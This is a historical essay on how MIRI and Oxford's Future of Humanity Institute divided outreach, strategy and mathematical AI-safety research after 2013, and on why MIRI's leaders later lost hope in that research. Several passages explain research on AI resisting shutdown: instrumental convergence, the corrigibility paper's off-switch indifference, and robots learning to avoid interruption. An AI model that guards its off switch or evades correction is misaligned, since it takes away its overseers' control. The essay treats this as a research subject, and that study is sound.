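# The end of the division of labor between MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

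## The two institutes and what each was for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University. Both worked on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could end human history. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research, and on 16 April 2024 Oxford closed FHI. Together these events ended a division of labor that dated from 2013. MIRI had concentrated on mathematics and, as MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set out, had left most public outreach and strategic research to FHI and a few others.

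### The danger both had in mind

FHI's central concept was existential risk. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an oral history by one of FHI's first researchers, explains it as the ways humanity could go extinct early or lose its long-term potential. By this definition, a plague that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one, because humanity could lose its long-term potential.

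In a 2003 paper on what he called astronomical waste, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, had given a reason for putting such risks first. If we add up the well-being of everyone who might ever live, and the future could be as large as physics allows, then every year of delay in reaching that future wastes an enormous amount of well-being. Even a small rise in the chance of never reaching it wastes far more, so by this measure safety matters more than speed.

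Superintelligence means an AI that is far better than people at practically every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. MIRI had worked on this problem for about a decade, under the name "Friendly AI", before anyone coined the term "alignment".

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote up two theses against the hope that a very intelligent machine would turn out to be well-meaning. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine could be brilliant and care only about something trivial. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals have reason to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with nearly any goal. Neither thesis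 shows that disaster is likely, but they undermine the assumption MIRI started from, that intelligence brings good behaviour.

### MIRI before 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and they wanted to speed up AI. According to MIRI's later account, they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence entailed greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky looked into the problem and decided he had been completely wrong about this, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

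The turn was probably less abrupt than that makes it sound. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose on the institute's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. So the idea that someone might have to design friendliness into the AI was there almost from the start, and the institute kept trying to build the AI in the meantime. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003.

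For the first four years "the institute" was just Yudkowsky, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It began to grow in 2004, moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and by 2006 was putting most of its effort into outreach, partly to recruit. In 2003 Yudkowsky had told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The book began as several years of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky used them to start LessWrong, a community blog, in 2009. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

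This worked rather well as a way of building a community. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first found it through LessWrong, and several of its larger donors through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. But community building left little time for research. When MIRI reviewed its published work on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012, it listed a few non-technical papers, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three papers it called "somewhat technical". MIRI added that Yudkowsky had made much more progress in private than he had published, which outsiders could not check.

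Luke Muehlhauser arrived at MIRI as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He was in charge when it sold the Summit, took its present name in January 2013 and moved toward mathematics, and he wrote its self-reviews for 2013. Nate Soares taught himself enough mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks to attend one of its workshops in 2013, and succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015. Malo Bourgon was program manager in 2013 and became chief executive a decade later. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

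### FHI before 2013

Bostrom, a Swede who had studied physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy, was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy by 2001. How he got an institute is not entirely clear. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom learned from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it was enough to pay a few people for three years.

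In October 2005, FHI announced on the first version of its website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Its day-to-day work was narrower. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Oxford's part covered the use of drugs and other means to improve thinking. During this period, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, which applies to people who object to raising a human trait such as intelligence. If they don't want to lower it either, they owe some explanation of why the present level happens to be the best one. Without one, we may suspect that they are simply biased toward the way things are.

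The topic suited both the grant-givers and Bostrom, who had long been a transhumanist, an enthusiast for radically improving human biology and lifespan. Sandberg admits that FHI sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills, and that its members felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise as academic work. Its director and three salaried researchers produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. That is a startling number compared with MIRI's list for 2000 to 2012, but it covers every subject FHI worked on and shows little about how much of the work was relevant to AI.

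Anders Sandberg, one of those three, joined in January 2006 with a background in neuroscience and an interest in whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain into software. Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, helped found effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out which ways of doing good achieve the most. He later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a popular book on existential risk. Armstrong began working on technical AI safety at FHI in 2011.

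By then FHI was moving away from human enhancement. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and enhancement seemed likely to have much smaller effects in the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI grew until it displaced the others, and the book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Sandberg says the pivot began with a January 2011 conference, the institute's first explicitly about AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated among the guests. Daniel Dewey joined Armstrong on technical safety in 2012.

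The two institutes already had ties by this point. Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and Yudkowsky posted his first plans to its mailing list in 2000. His blog posts originally ran on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, started in 2006 and which FHI counted as part of its outreach. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Armstrong attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory in 2010, and Dewey was also a MIRI research associate. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows the two staffs thinking about future plans over breakfast in December 2012.

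### Two kinds of research

In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser defined strategic research as work to clarify how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to nudge it toward good outcomes, with superintelligence in mind. FHI came to use a broader term, macrostrategy, for the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term prospects, whatever the technology.

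A typical question in strategy research is how much safety several teams will give up in a race to build the first superintelligence, if the first to finish wins everything and each team can go faster by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this situation in *Racing to the Precipice* and showed that winner-takes-all conditions can push teams to rush. The paper is on both MIRI's list of its own output for 2013 and the list of key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute published when it closed.

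Strategy research can seldom settle questions by experiment. Muehlhauser thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question, meaning evidence that is twice as likely if one answer is true as if the other is. Such evidence would move someone from 50 percent confidence in an answer to about 67 percent.

Agent foundations is the later name for what MIRI in 2013 still called Friendly AI research, or at least for its mathematical part. It is the study of what it means, in mathematical terms, for an idealised agent to reason well, decide well and have goals. MIRI described its method as turning a philosophical puzzle into a precise mathematical problem, and then developing that into an engineering problem.

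One of these problems concerns self-trust. Imagine an AI that can rewrite its own code, but installs a new version only if it can prove the new version will act well. The new version will also act on what it can prove, so the first AI has to establish that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the first AI has to establish that everything it can prove itself is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can do this. The AI could give its successor weaker axioms, but the successor would then have to give its own successor weaker ones still, and the axioms would weaken with each version. This leaves open how an agent can rationally trust a copy of itself, let alone an improved version. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 paper, and MIRI called it the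 Löbian obstacle.

The aim was to understand a simplified case, in which an AI chooses its actions by proving theorems about its successors, before anyone had to build a more complicated real system. No AI of the time worked this way.

### A charity and a university unit

MIRI is a 501(c)(3), an American nonprofit exempt from federal income tax. It has its own board and bank account, and it can hire anyone it can afford. MIRI saw this independence as an advantage over universities, which load their best researchers with teaching, grant-writing and committee work. In 2013 it kept four operations staff to one researcher, partly to spare the researcher this work. But 501(c)(3) charities face limits on political advocacy, and MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that this somewhat restricted its policy work.

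It also meant depending on donations. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important funder until 2015. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans ran a similar match of up to $125,000 five years later. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given over $14.7 million. MIRI had no parent institution that could close it or support it when it ran into trouble. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, and in 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, publicly explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI.

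FHI had no such independence, because it was a unit of the university and organizationally part of the Faculty of Philosophy. When Sandberg applied for his job, he explained neuroscience to Faculty staff. Outside members sat on the appointment panels, and Sandberg thinks this limited whom FHI could choose. It was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. It was also nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 percent of them.

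Even after the funder and the university had approved a grant, FHI could not spend it until the money had passed into an account within the Faculty. For one small grant this took 308 emails, and an FHI administrator jokingly named that amount of effort "the Oxford". The Faculty could also stop FHI from hiring or raising funds, as it did from 2020, and FHI could not then simply carry on by itself, however many willing donors it had.

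FHI put up with this because the drawbacks were smaller in the early years and it had other supporters inside Oxford. The school created by Martin's gift worked across departments and encouraged work on large questions, and a centre for practical ethics, Savulescu's field, shared its offices with FHI. Oxford also lent respectability to subjects that badly needed it. In a 2018 poem about the arrangement, Bostrom noted that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". MIRI valued that respectability too. One of the two reasons MIRI (2013) gave for planning to spend less on outreach was that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had the prestige of elite universities, which MIRI could not match.

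## What was divided in 2013, and how strictly

In April 2013 MIRI said in a post called *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it had decided to put less effort into public outreach and to shift its research toward the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had spent dozens of hours planning since January, with advice from more than twenty outsiders.

The second decision needs explaining because MIRI counted several activities as research. Besides strategic research, these included expository research, which meant clearly explaining what people at MIRI or FHI already thought but had never properly written up. MIRI also split Friendly AI research into mathematics, where a problem could already be stated precisely, like the Löbian obstacle, and philosophy, where nobody could yet do that, as with the problem of how to extrapolate human values. MIRI hoped the philosophy problems would eventually become mathematical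 ones, as happened with the vague notion of information when Claude Shannon gave it a measure in 1948.

For 2013 MIRI put the mathematics first. It would invest little in exposition, and strategy would take a minority of the research budget.

MIRI gave FHI as a reason for only some of these changes. FHI had recently stepped up its own outreach about AI, and Bostrom's forthcoming book would explain the basics, so MIRI could do less outreach and exposition. MIRI wrote that it was pleased to see FHI's strategy work, but it listed other reasons for limiting its own. MIRI therefore handed over mainly outreach in 2013. It first wrote in its June 2014 plan that it would finish a few strategic projects and then leave most of that work to FHI.

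MIRI also handed work to groups other than FHI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that MIRI had spun off, took over rationality training. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that ran courses on new technology, bought the Singularity Summit. By June 2014 MIRI was leaving outreach to FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at MIT, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others such as the writer James Barrat. Describing the division as one between MIRI and FHI alone is a simplification, but a fair one for strategy, because MIRI expected CSER and FLI to help with strategy only if they hired researchers.

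### Agreement, decision or pattern

"Division of labor" could mean that the two institutes agreed on who would do what, that MIRI chose to specialize knowing what FHI was doing, or that the two drifted into different work without planning to and people noticed only later.

The evidence mostly fits a choice by MIRI rather than an agreement with FHI. In both planning posts, MIRI described its own decisions and did not mention a promise from FHI. Some of the twenty-odd advisors may have worked at FHI, but MIRI did not name them in the post, and asking for advice is not the same as negotiating. Sandberg gives internal reasons for how FHI came to concentrate on AI, chiefly that the AI chapter of Bostrom's book kept growing, and describes no arrangement with MIRI.

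The order of events also supports this. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced its purchase of the Summit and said that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was becoming more focused on research. Later that month, in the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in its operations since 2006. He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and could now treat that job as done well enough.

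MIRI's earlier plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, already included spinning off CFAR so that MIRI could concentrate on AI safety. MIRI then still meant to keep the Summit and make it more profitable, to have at least one source of income besides donations, but it gave up that income when it sold the conference. MIRI was therefore already narrowing its role before the planning round of early 2013, in which it gave FHI's outreach as a reason for cutting its own.

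A photograph from December 2012, the month of the sale, shows the two staffs at breakfast, and its caption says they were discussing future plans. MIRI's staff probably said something about where they were heading. But the caption also calls it a post-conference breakfast, and FHI had just hosted a conference on AI in Oxford, which is enough to explain why they ate together. The caption was written later, because it uses a name MIRI only took in January 2013. The photograph is good evidence that the institutes talked but very weak evidence that they agreed on anything.

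Muehlhauser described the division of labor within months of choosing it, so at least for MIRI it was not just a pattern that people noticed afterwards. In October 2013 he and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptical outsiders, and MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Muehlhauser told them that for most of its history MIRI had been busy with strategy, community building and rationality training, and that CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, were now doing these things. For FHI, "pattern" may be the better word. FHI did more of the strategy and outreach in the following years, but it had started that work on its own and nothing bound it to continue.

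### MIRI's reasons

MIRI's case for the change rested on five premises:

1. It was unclear that additional public outreach would achieve much.
2. FHI and CSER were increasing their outreach, and they had the prestige of elite universities, which MIRI could not match.
3. Good strategy research was hard to buy. Very few people had the knowledge and ability for it, and others could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been clearly written up.
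4. MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research.
5. Mathematics could win the attention of academics more easily than strategy could.

The first two premises support the cut in outreach, but they are in slight tension. If more outreach achieved little, FHI's skill at it should hardly have mattered. MIRI probably meant that more outreach *by MIRI* would achieve little, which is sensible but makes the first premise depend on the second. Events over the next year supported the second premise. By June 2014, MIRI credited FHI, CSER and FLI with substantial success, partly because of their university ties and impressive advisory boards.

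MIRI thought additional strategy research would be highly valuable if it was good enough, and doubted only that money could produce it. MIRI was partly responsible for this obstacle. In its review of 2013, it admitted that it and FHI had an unusually large backlog of strategic work that they had completed but not clearly explained anywhere. Muehlhauser concluded there that writing up this backlog was usually worth more per hour than new strategic research, although less than a year earlier MIRI had decided to invest little in exposition.

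MIRI supported the premise about academic attention with a theory and an anecdote. It argued that a strategy paper about AI tends to cross several disciplines, be speculative, and rest on assumptions that other researchers may reject, such as the orthogonality thesis. A mathematician with the right background, however, can quickly grasp a crisply stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring whether it matters for the future of humanity. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of one result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it.

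MIRI also took encouragement from its first research workshop, held with four people in November 2012. They found a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their system assigns probabilities to sentences instead of marking them true or false, and it can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though not exactly. MIRI expected further workshops to cost only about $5,000 each, and preferred to test several formats before hiring anyone.

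A Fields medallist's comment showed interest, but MIRI needed people who would do the work. The workshops gave mixed evidence on whether it could find them. MIRI found its two new researchers of 2014 through the workshops, but it also learned that newcomers struggled to contribute without better tutorials and more time to think. MIRI had made much the same complaint about strategy research, where new people couldn't catch up because nobody had explained the existing work. Mathematics may still have been easier to enter than strategy research, but by less than MIRI had supposed in April 2013.

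Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had somewhat different reasons for supporting the change. Muehlhauser had favoured a focus on strategy until the beginning of 2013. In the October conversation he said he now expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how close the designs for a good AI are to designs for one that would be worse than an indifferent machine. He also thought that technical problems attracted more capable people, some of whom would then turn to strategy. He was already recruiting workshop participants into a reading group for the draft of *Superintelligence*.

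Yudkowsky argued more simply that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project thirty years later with results that would make its nearly finished system safe. He thought the builders, at MIRI or elsewhere, would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser's argument relied a good deal on FHI, which freed MIRI from other duties, but Yudkowsky's would have favoured the mathematics even if FHI had never existed.

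### Comparative and absolute advantage

In economics, someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do to perform it. They don't have to be better at it than everyone else, which would be an absolute advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each institute could produce the following in a year if it worked on only one kind of paper.

| | Strategy papers | Mathematics papers |
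|---|---|---|
| FHI | 8 | 4 |
| MIRI | 2 | 2 |

Here FHI has an absolute advantage in both. But FHI gives up two strategy papers for each mathematics paper it writes, while MIRI gives up only one, so MIRI has the comparative advantage in mathematics. If both institutes split their time evenly, they produce a total of five strategy papers and three mathematics papers. If MIRI does only mathematics while FHI spends three quarters of its year on strategy and one quarter on mathematics, they produce six strategy papers and three mathematics papers with the same amount of work.

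The gain depends on FHI changing what it does as well. If MIRI moves entirely to mathematics and FHI keeps splitting its time evenly, they produce four papers of each kind. That is one more mathematics paper and one fewer strategy paper than under the even split, which is an improvement only if the mathematics paper is worth more. MIRI specialised without an agreement, so it could hope that FHI would adjust, or notice that FHI was moving in a convenient direction anyway, but it could not rely on FHI to do so.

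MIRI supported its claim of comparative advantage by pointing out that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, and that its workshops had made MIRI a hub for the subject. Both points are evidence of absolute advantage, because they compare MIRI's ability in mathematics with that of others but leave out what MIRI would give up by doing it.

This gap is easy to fill for outreach. If MIRI was better than FHI at the mathematics and FHI was better than MIRI at outreach, then MIRI had a comparative advantage in mathematics relative to outreach, whatever the exact figures. MIRI claimed that both conditions held, with some evidence for each.

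The same step doesn't work for strategy. MIRI never claimed to be worse at strategy than FHI, and it had reason to think itself rather good. Two of its staff had been working on strategy that spring, and it thought very few people could contribute to the field at all. If MIRI had been twice as productive as FHI at mathematics but three times as productive at strategy, its comparative advantage would have been in strategy, and it should have specialised in that despite its absolute advantage in mathematics. These numbers are hypothetical and show only that Yudkowsky's lead in mathematics was not enough to decide which field MIRI should choose. MIRI's arguments about buying research and attracting academics were better reasons to prefer mathematics to strategy.

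### Objections in 2013

The charge that MIRI was neglecting strategy came up on LessWrong, in the discussion of Wei Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2013). Dai, a cryptographer and a regular on the site, feared that a team building a Friendly AI might be too biased to notice that its design was unsafe. Readers suggested remedies, such as having rival teams check each other's work. Muehlhauser then asked whether the question had any immediate bearing on policy.

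Dai thought it did. He expected all the reasonable safeguards to at least double the resources a project needed, and to slow it down relative to projects run by people who did not care about safety. Work on Friendly AI therefore looked less useful to him than before, and it could do harm by bringing advanced AI closer. Someone who joined to work on safety problems might find that one of them depended on making AI more capable, and switch to working on that. He saw no such drawback in work on strategy, and thought too few talented people were doing it. He could not understand why MIRI was making a big push to popularise Friendly AI research and "almost no efforts" to interest people in strategy.

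Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He had begun a long series of posts on AI strategy, and he was publishing strategic analyses and interviewing experts on MIRI's blog. MIRI had also paid Shulman for years to work mostly on strategy. As for the danger, he thought it very unlikely that a nonprofit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an advanced AI of some kind, or even speed up progress much. He saw the value of MIRI's work in adding to the safety effort behind an AI, and asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of that effort to one with 40.

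Dai was not sure he would. A machine that is indifferent to people might kill them, but one whose goals are almost right could do something worse, such as keep them alive and suffering. Muehlhauser accepted that this was possible and said the question deserved more analysis than anyone had written down. He considered the question a good example of what MIRI might learn about from the technical work. When Dai asked what strategic information the work had produced so far, Muehlhauser answered that it had produced very little, since MIRI had not been doing it for long.

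They also argued about the premise that strategy research was hard to buy. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known many of the important arguments for five years or more without writing them down. He had repeatedly tried to get these ideas onto paper, and offering the two men more money would not have helped. Dai found this crazy, and Muehlhauser agreed, but they drew opposite conclusions. Dai argued that if the insiders were not going to write down their ideas, other people should work them out again in public, and that they only needed to catch up with what was already public to start. In his view, MIRI was discouraging them by implying that they had to catch up with the insiders.

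Dai's strongest point seems to be that MIRI had called further exposition of doubtful value while its director was lamenting how much nobody had written up. In response, Muehlhauser changed the April post to say that he meant exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase", and agreed to try posting rougher strategic thoughts on LessWrong to start a discussion. He later judged that the experiment seemed to have failed, though a reader told him the post had been useful.

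A related post on the site, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, challenged the technical plan on different grounds. It took an outside view, which judges a project by how similar projects have fared, and argued from past attempts to solve philosophical problems that a future Friendly AI team would be very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the ones it needed. MIRI had put the mathematics ahead of the philosophy for 2013 because progress there was easier, so this difficulty would remain.

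The outsiders in the October conversation were more interested in whether MIRI had chosen the right technical work. They were Karnofsky of GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that builders had to design safety in from the start. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later they could add safety to a system. Designing it in from the start, he thought, needed the least technical research but much more outreach.

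Yudkowsky held that safety had to come first in the design. If Steinhardt was right, this was the approach on his scale that relied most on persuading other builders, yet MIRI was reducing its outreach. MIRI could answer that FHI and others would do the persuading, or, as Yudkowsky hoped, that a project which already shared its concern would come along. Amodei questioned a different assumption, that an AI would necessarily be dangerous because it contained parts, such as a vision system, whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky said he could accept many such parts, so long as they did not control how the system modified itself.

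### Work on both sides of the line

The two institutes' work in 2013, the first year of the new policy, fit the division only loosely. The plainest exception was Shulman, one of the main researchers on MIRI's staff, who spent much of the year on strategy, the sort of work MIRI was supposedly giving up. MIRI had expected him to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, though his arrangement had presumably changed by the end of the year, when Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's full-time staff. Yudkowsky had also spent most of January to March on strategy, studying how quickly a self-improving AI might gain in ability.

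MIRI's output was mixed as well. MIRI counted four strategic or expository papers that it published itself in 2013, four more aimed at journals, four book chapters from earlier years, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. Each interview took a few hours of staff time, while a long blog post could take up to 60. MIRI staff also gave more than 100 hours of feedback on drafts of *Superintelligence*, which later became FHI's best-known work of strategy and outreach.

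Outreach also continued. After MIRI changed its web address in March 2013, it recorded an average of 28,613 visitors a month, about double the traffic to the old site. Still, MIRI did shift toward mathematics. By its own estimate, it published roughly as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, though the earlier total was small.

Three of the four papers aimed at journals had authors from both institutes, so measuring the division by counting each institute's papers would count these three twice. Shulman and Bostrom wrote about selecting embryos for intelligence, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote about why the world needed Friendly AI. Armstrong and Bostrom of FHI wrote the third with Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*, which modeled competing AI teams.

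The exceptions at FHI began before 2013, with Armstrong's and Dewey's work on technical safety. MIRI's own examples of the mathematical research it wanted to concentrate on included two papers from 2011 and 2012 by Dewey, an FHI employee, so it is hard to argue that mathematics belonged to MIRI.

*Corrigibility* (2015) went further, because it was a joint paper on one of MIRI's central technical problems. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote it with Armstrong. An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off, even though nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist. One approach, which Armstrong had described in an FHI report in 2010, is to make the AI indifferent to its off switch. Suppose an AI expects to score 10 points if it keeps working and 4 if someone switches it off. If the designers add 6 points to the second outcome, the AI expects the same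 score either way and gains nothing by guarding the switch or tricking someone into pressing it.

But such an AI also has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any new machine it designs. The four authors found no proposal that met all their requirements. The idea they were examining had come from Oxford, two years before MIRI's first research workshop.

FHI's later technical work moved further from MIRI's. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a paper on interruptible agents that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. If people keep stopping a robot before it finishes a task, the robot may learn to avoid the place where they stop it. Armstrong and Orseau worked out when a learning method is unaffected by such interruptions, and found that one common method already is, while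 another needs to be modified.

Owain Evans and his colleagues at FHI worked on how a program might learn human values by watching what people do. This is difficult partly because people make mistakes. A program that sees someone procrastinate might conclude that they value the delay, so Evans's group modelled people as agents who procrastinate and misjudge things. In another project, a human overseer blocked a learning program's catastrophic actions, and a second program then learned to do the blocking. Jan Leike also did technical safety work at FHI. Sandberg's photographs show him there in 2016 and in a safety discussion in January 2018.

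These researchers studied learning programs of the kind that AI laboratories were building, whereas MIRI's mathematics dealt mostly with idealised reasoners. Both were technical research, so the difference has little to do with the division of 2013, under which FHI's part was strategy and outreach.

FHI's outreach also gave it a reason to do technical work. According to Sandberg, many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's members began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. In 2014, MIRI heard that AI researchers who had taken the public warnings seriously were asking what they and their students could do about the problem, and it hoped to answer with a technical agenda. Computer scientists were easier to persuade that a problem was real if the person persuading them had published on it, which made it harder for FHI to do only the persuading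 and send researchers on to MIRI in Berkeley.

### How much was left by 2020

In about 2020 the division was still fairly clear in outreach and strategy. Bostrom had spoken at the United Nations in 2015, several FHI researchers had given evidence or presentations to the British parliament, and Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020. FHI had also started a program on AI governance in 2017, which grew into its largest team and later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. MIRI had focused on technical research, including a second, mostly unpublished research program that began in 2017.

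In technical safety there was no longer much of a division, if there had ever been one. FHI, which had around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic, was large enough to do technical research alongside its other work, and it let people set up their own groups with wide autonomy. MIRI's distinctive work was now agent foundations, a much narrower field than technical research as a whole. Even there, work at FHI challenged MIRI's approach. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI known for his early work on nanotechnology, criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He argued that a collection of specialised AI services could do much of what people wanted from a superintelligence. If he was right, the idealised agents in MIRI's mathematics were a poor guide to the systems people were likely to build.

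The division had therefore mostly limited MIRI. MIRI did less outreach and strategy because FHI was doing them, at least by Muehlhauser's account, while FHI still did technical work whenever it had people who wanted to. This is roughly what one would expect if only MIRI had decided to specialise.

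## Why MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own research

By 2020 MIRI had spent seven years leaving most outreach and strategy to others so that it could do technical research. Over the next three and a half years, its leaders lost hope in that research in stages. During that time they said three different things that are easy to confuse.

On 21 December 2020, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the research program MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* described the same outcome as "less concrete progress than we expected".

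In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that he thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field as a whole would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Harlan (2024) wrote more mildly in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve the problem in time.

The third claim was about agent foundations. MIRI wrote in its June 2024 newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

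None of these claims follows from the others. A research program can fail in a healthy field, and a whole field can be too slow without agent foundations being the slowest part of it. Agent foundations work continued at MIRI for three and a half years after the 2017 program ended, so that program's failure in 2020 can't fully explain what happened in 2024.

### The 2017 research program

In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, posted on 30 April 2017, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come sooner than they had expected. AGI means AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. One reason for this change was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles DeepMind had met while using existing techniques. Even so, MIRI put "medium-to-high"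 probability on AGI not arriving by 2035.

MIRI planned to spend the year on new research directions that it called very preliminary. MIRI (2017) told donors that it had been interested since 2015 in running several research programs at once, when it could support a larger team, and that agent foundations would continue alongside the new work. MIRI's planned spending rose from about $2.25 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the 2020 money went on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

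Soares gave the fullest public description of the program in *2018 Update* (2018), but left out the technical details. The program's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train most modern AI systems. They start with a network that has a huge number of adjustable values, measure how wrong its answers are, nudge each value in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. The resulting system can work very well without anyone understanding how it reaches its answers. MIRI wanted a method that was about as widely applicable but produced systems whose reasoning people could follow and direct. The method did not need to be faster or easier to use, and Soares warned that it would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

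As part of the program, MIRI also wanted to work out which parts of thinking could be made very transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into software. Its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer.

Soares thought this work had the same purpose as proving theorems about idealised agents, even though the two sound quite different. He called that purpose deconfusion, which means getting to the point where you can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too. Later mathematicians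 worked out better concepts, which students can now learn.

Soares believed that people were still confused about what it means for a system to optimise for something, or for its builders to aim it at a goal. This matters because developers who train an AI on one target may get a system that pursues another, just as evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Soares thought nobody understood training well enough to prevent this.

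The new work was also attractive because MIRI could hire for it. Agent foundations needed a rare kind of mathematician, while good engineers from many backgrounds could help build and test software. Benya Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the program about three years earlier. Soares wrote that none of the program's researchers expected it "to die soon", but two years and a month later he announced that it had largely failed.

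### Keeping the results private

In its 2018 update, MIRI also introduced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

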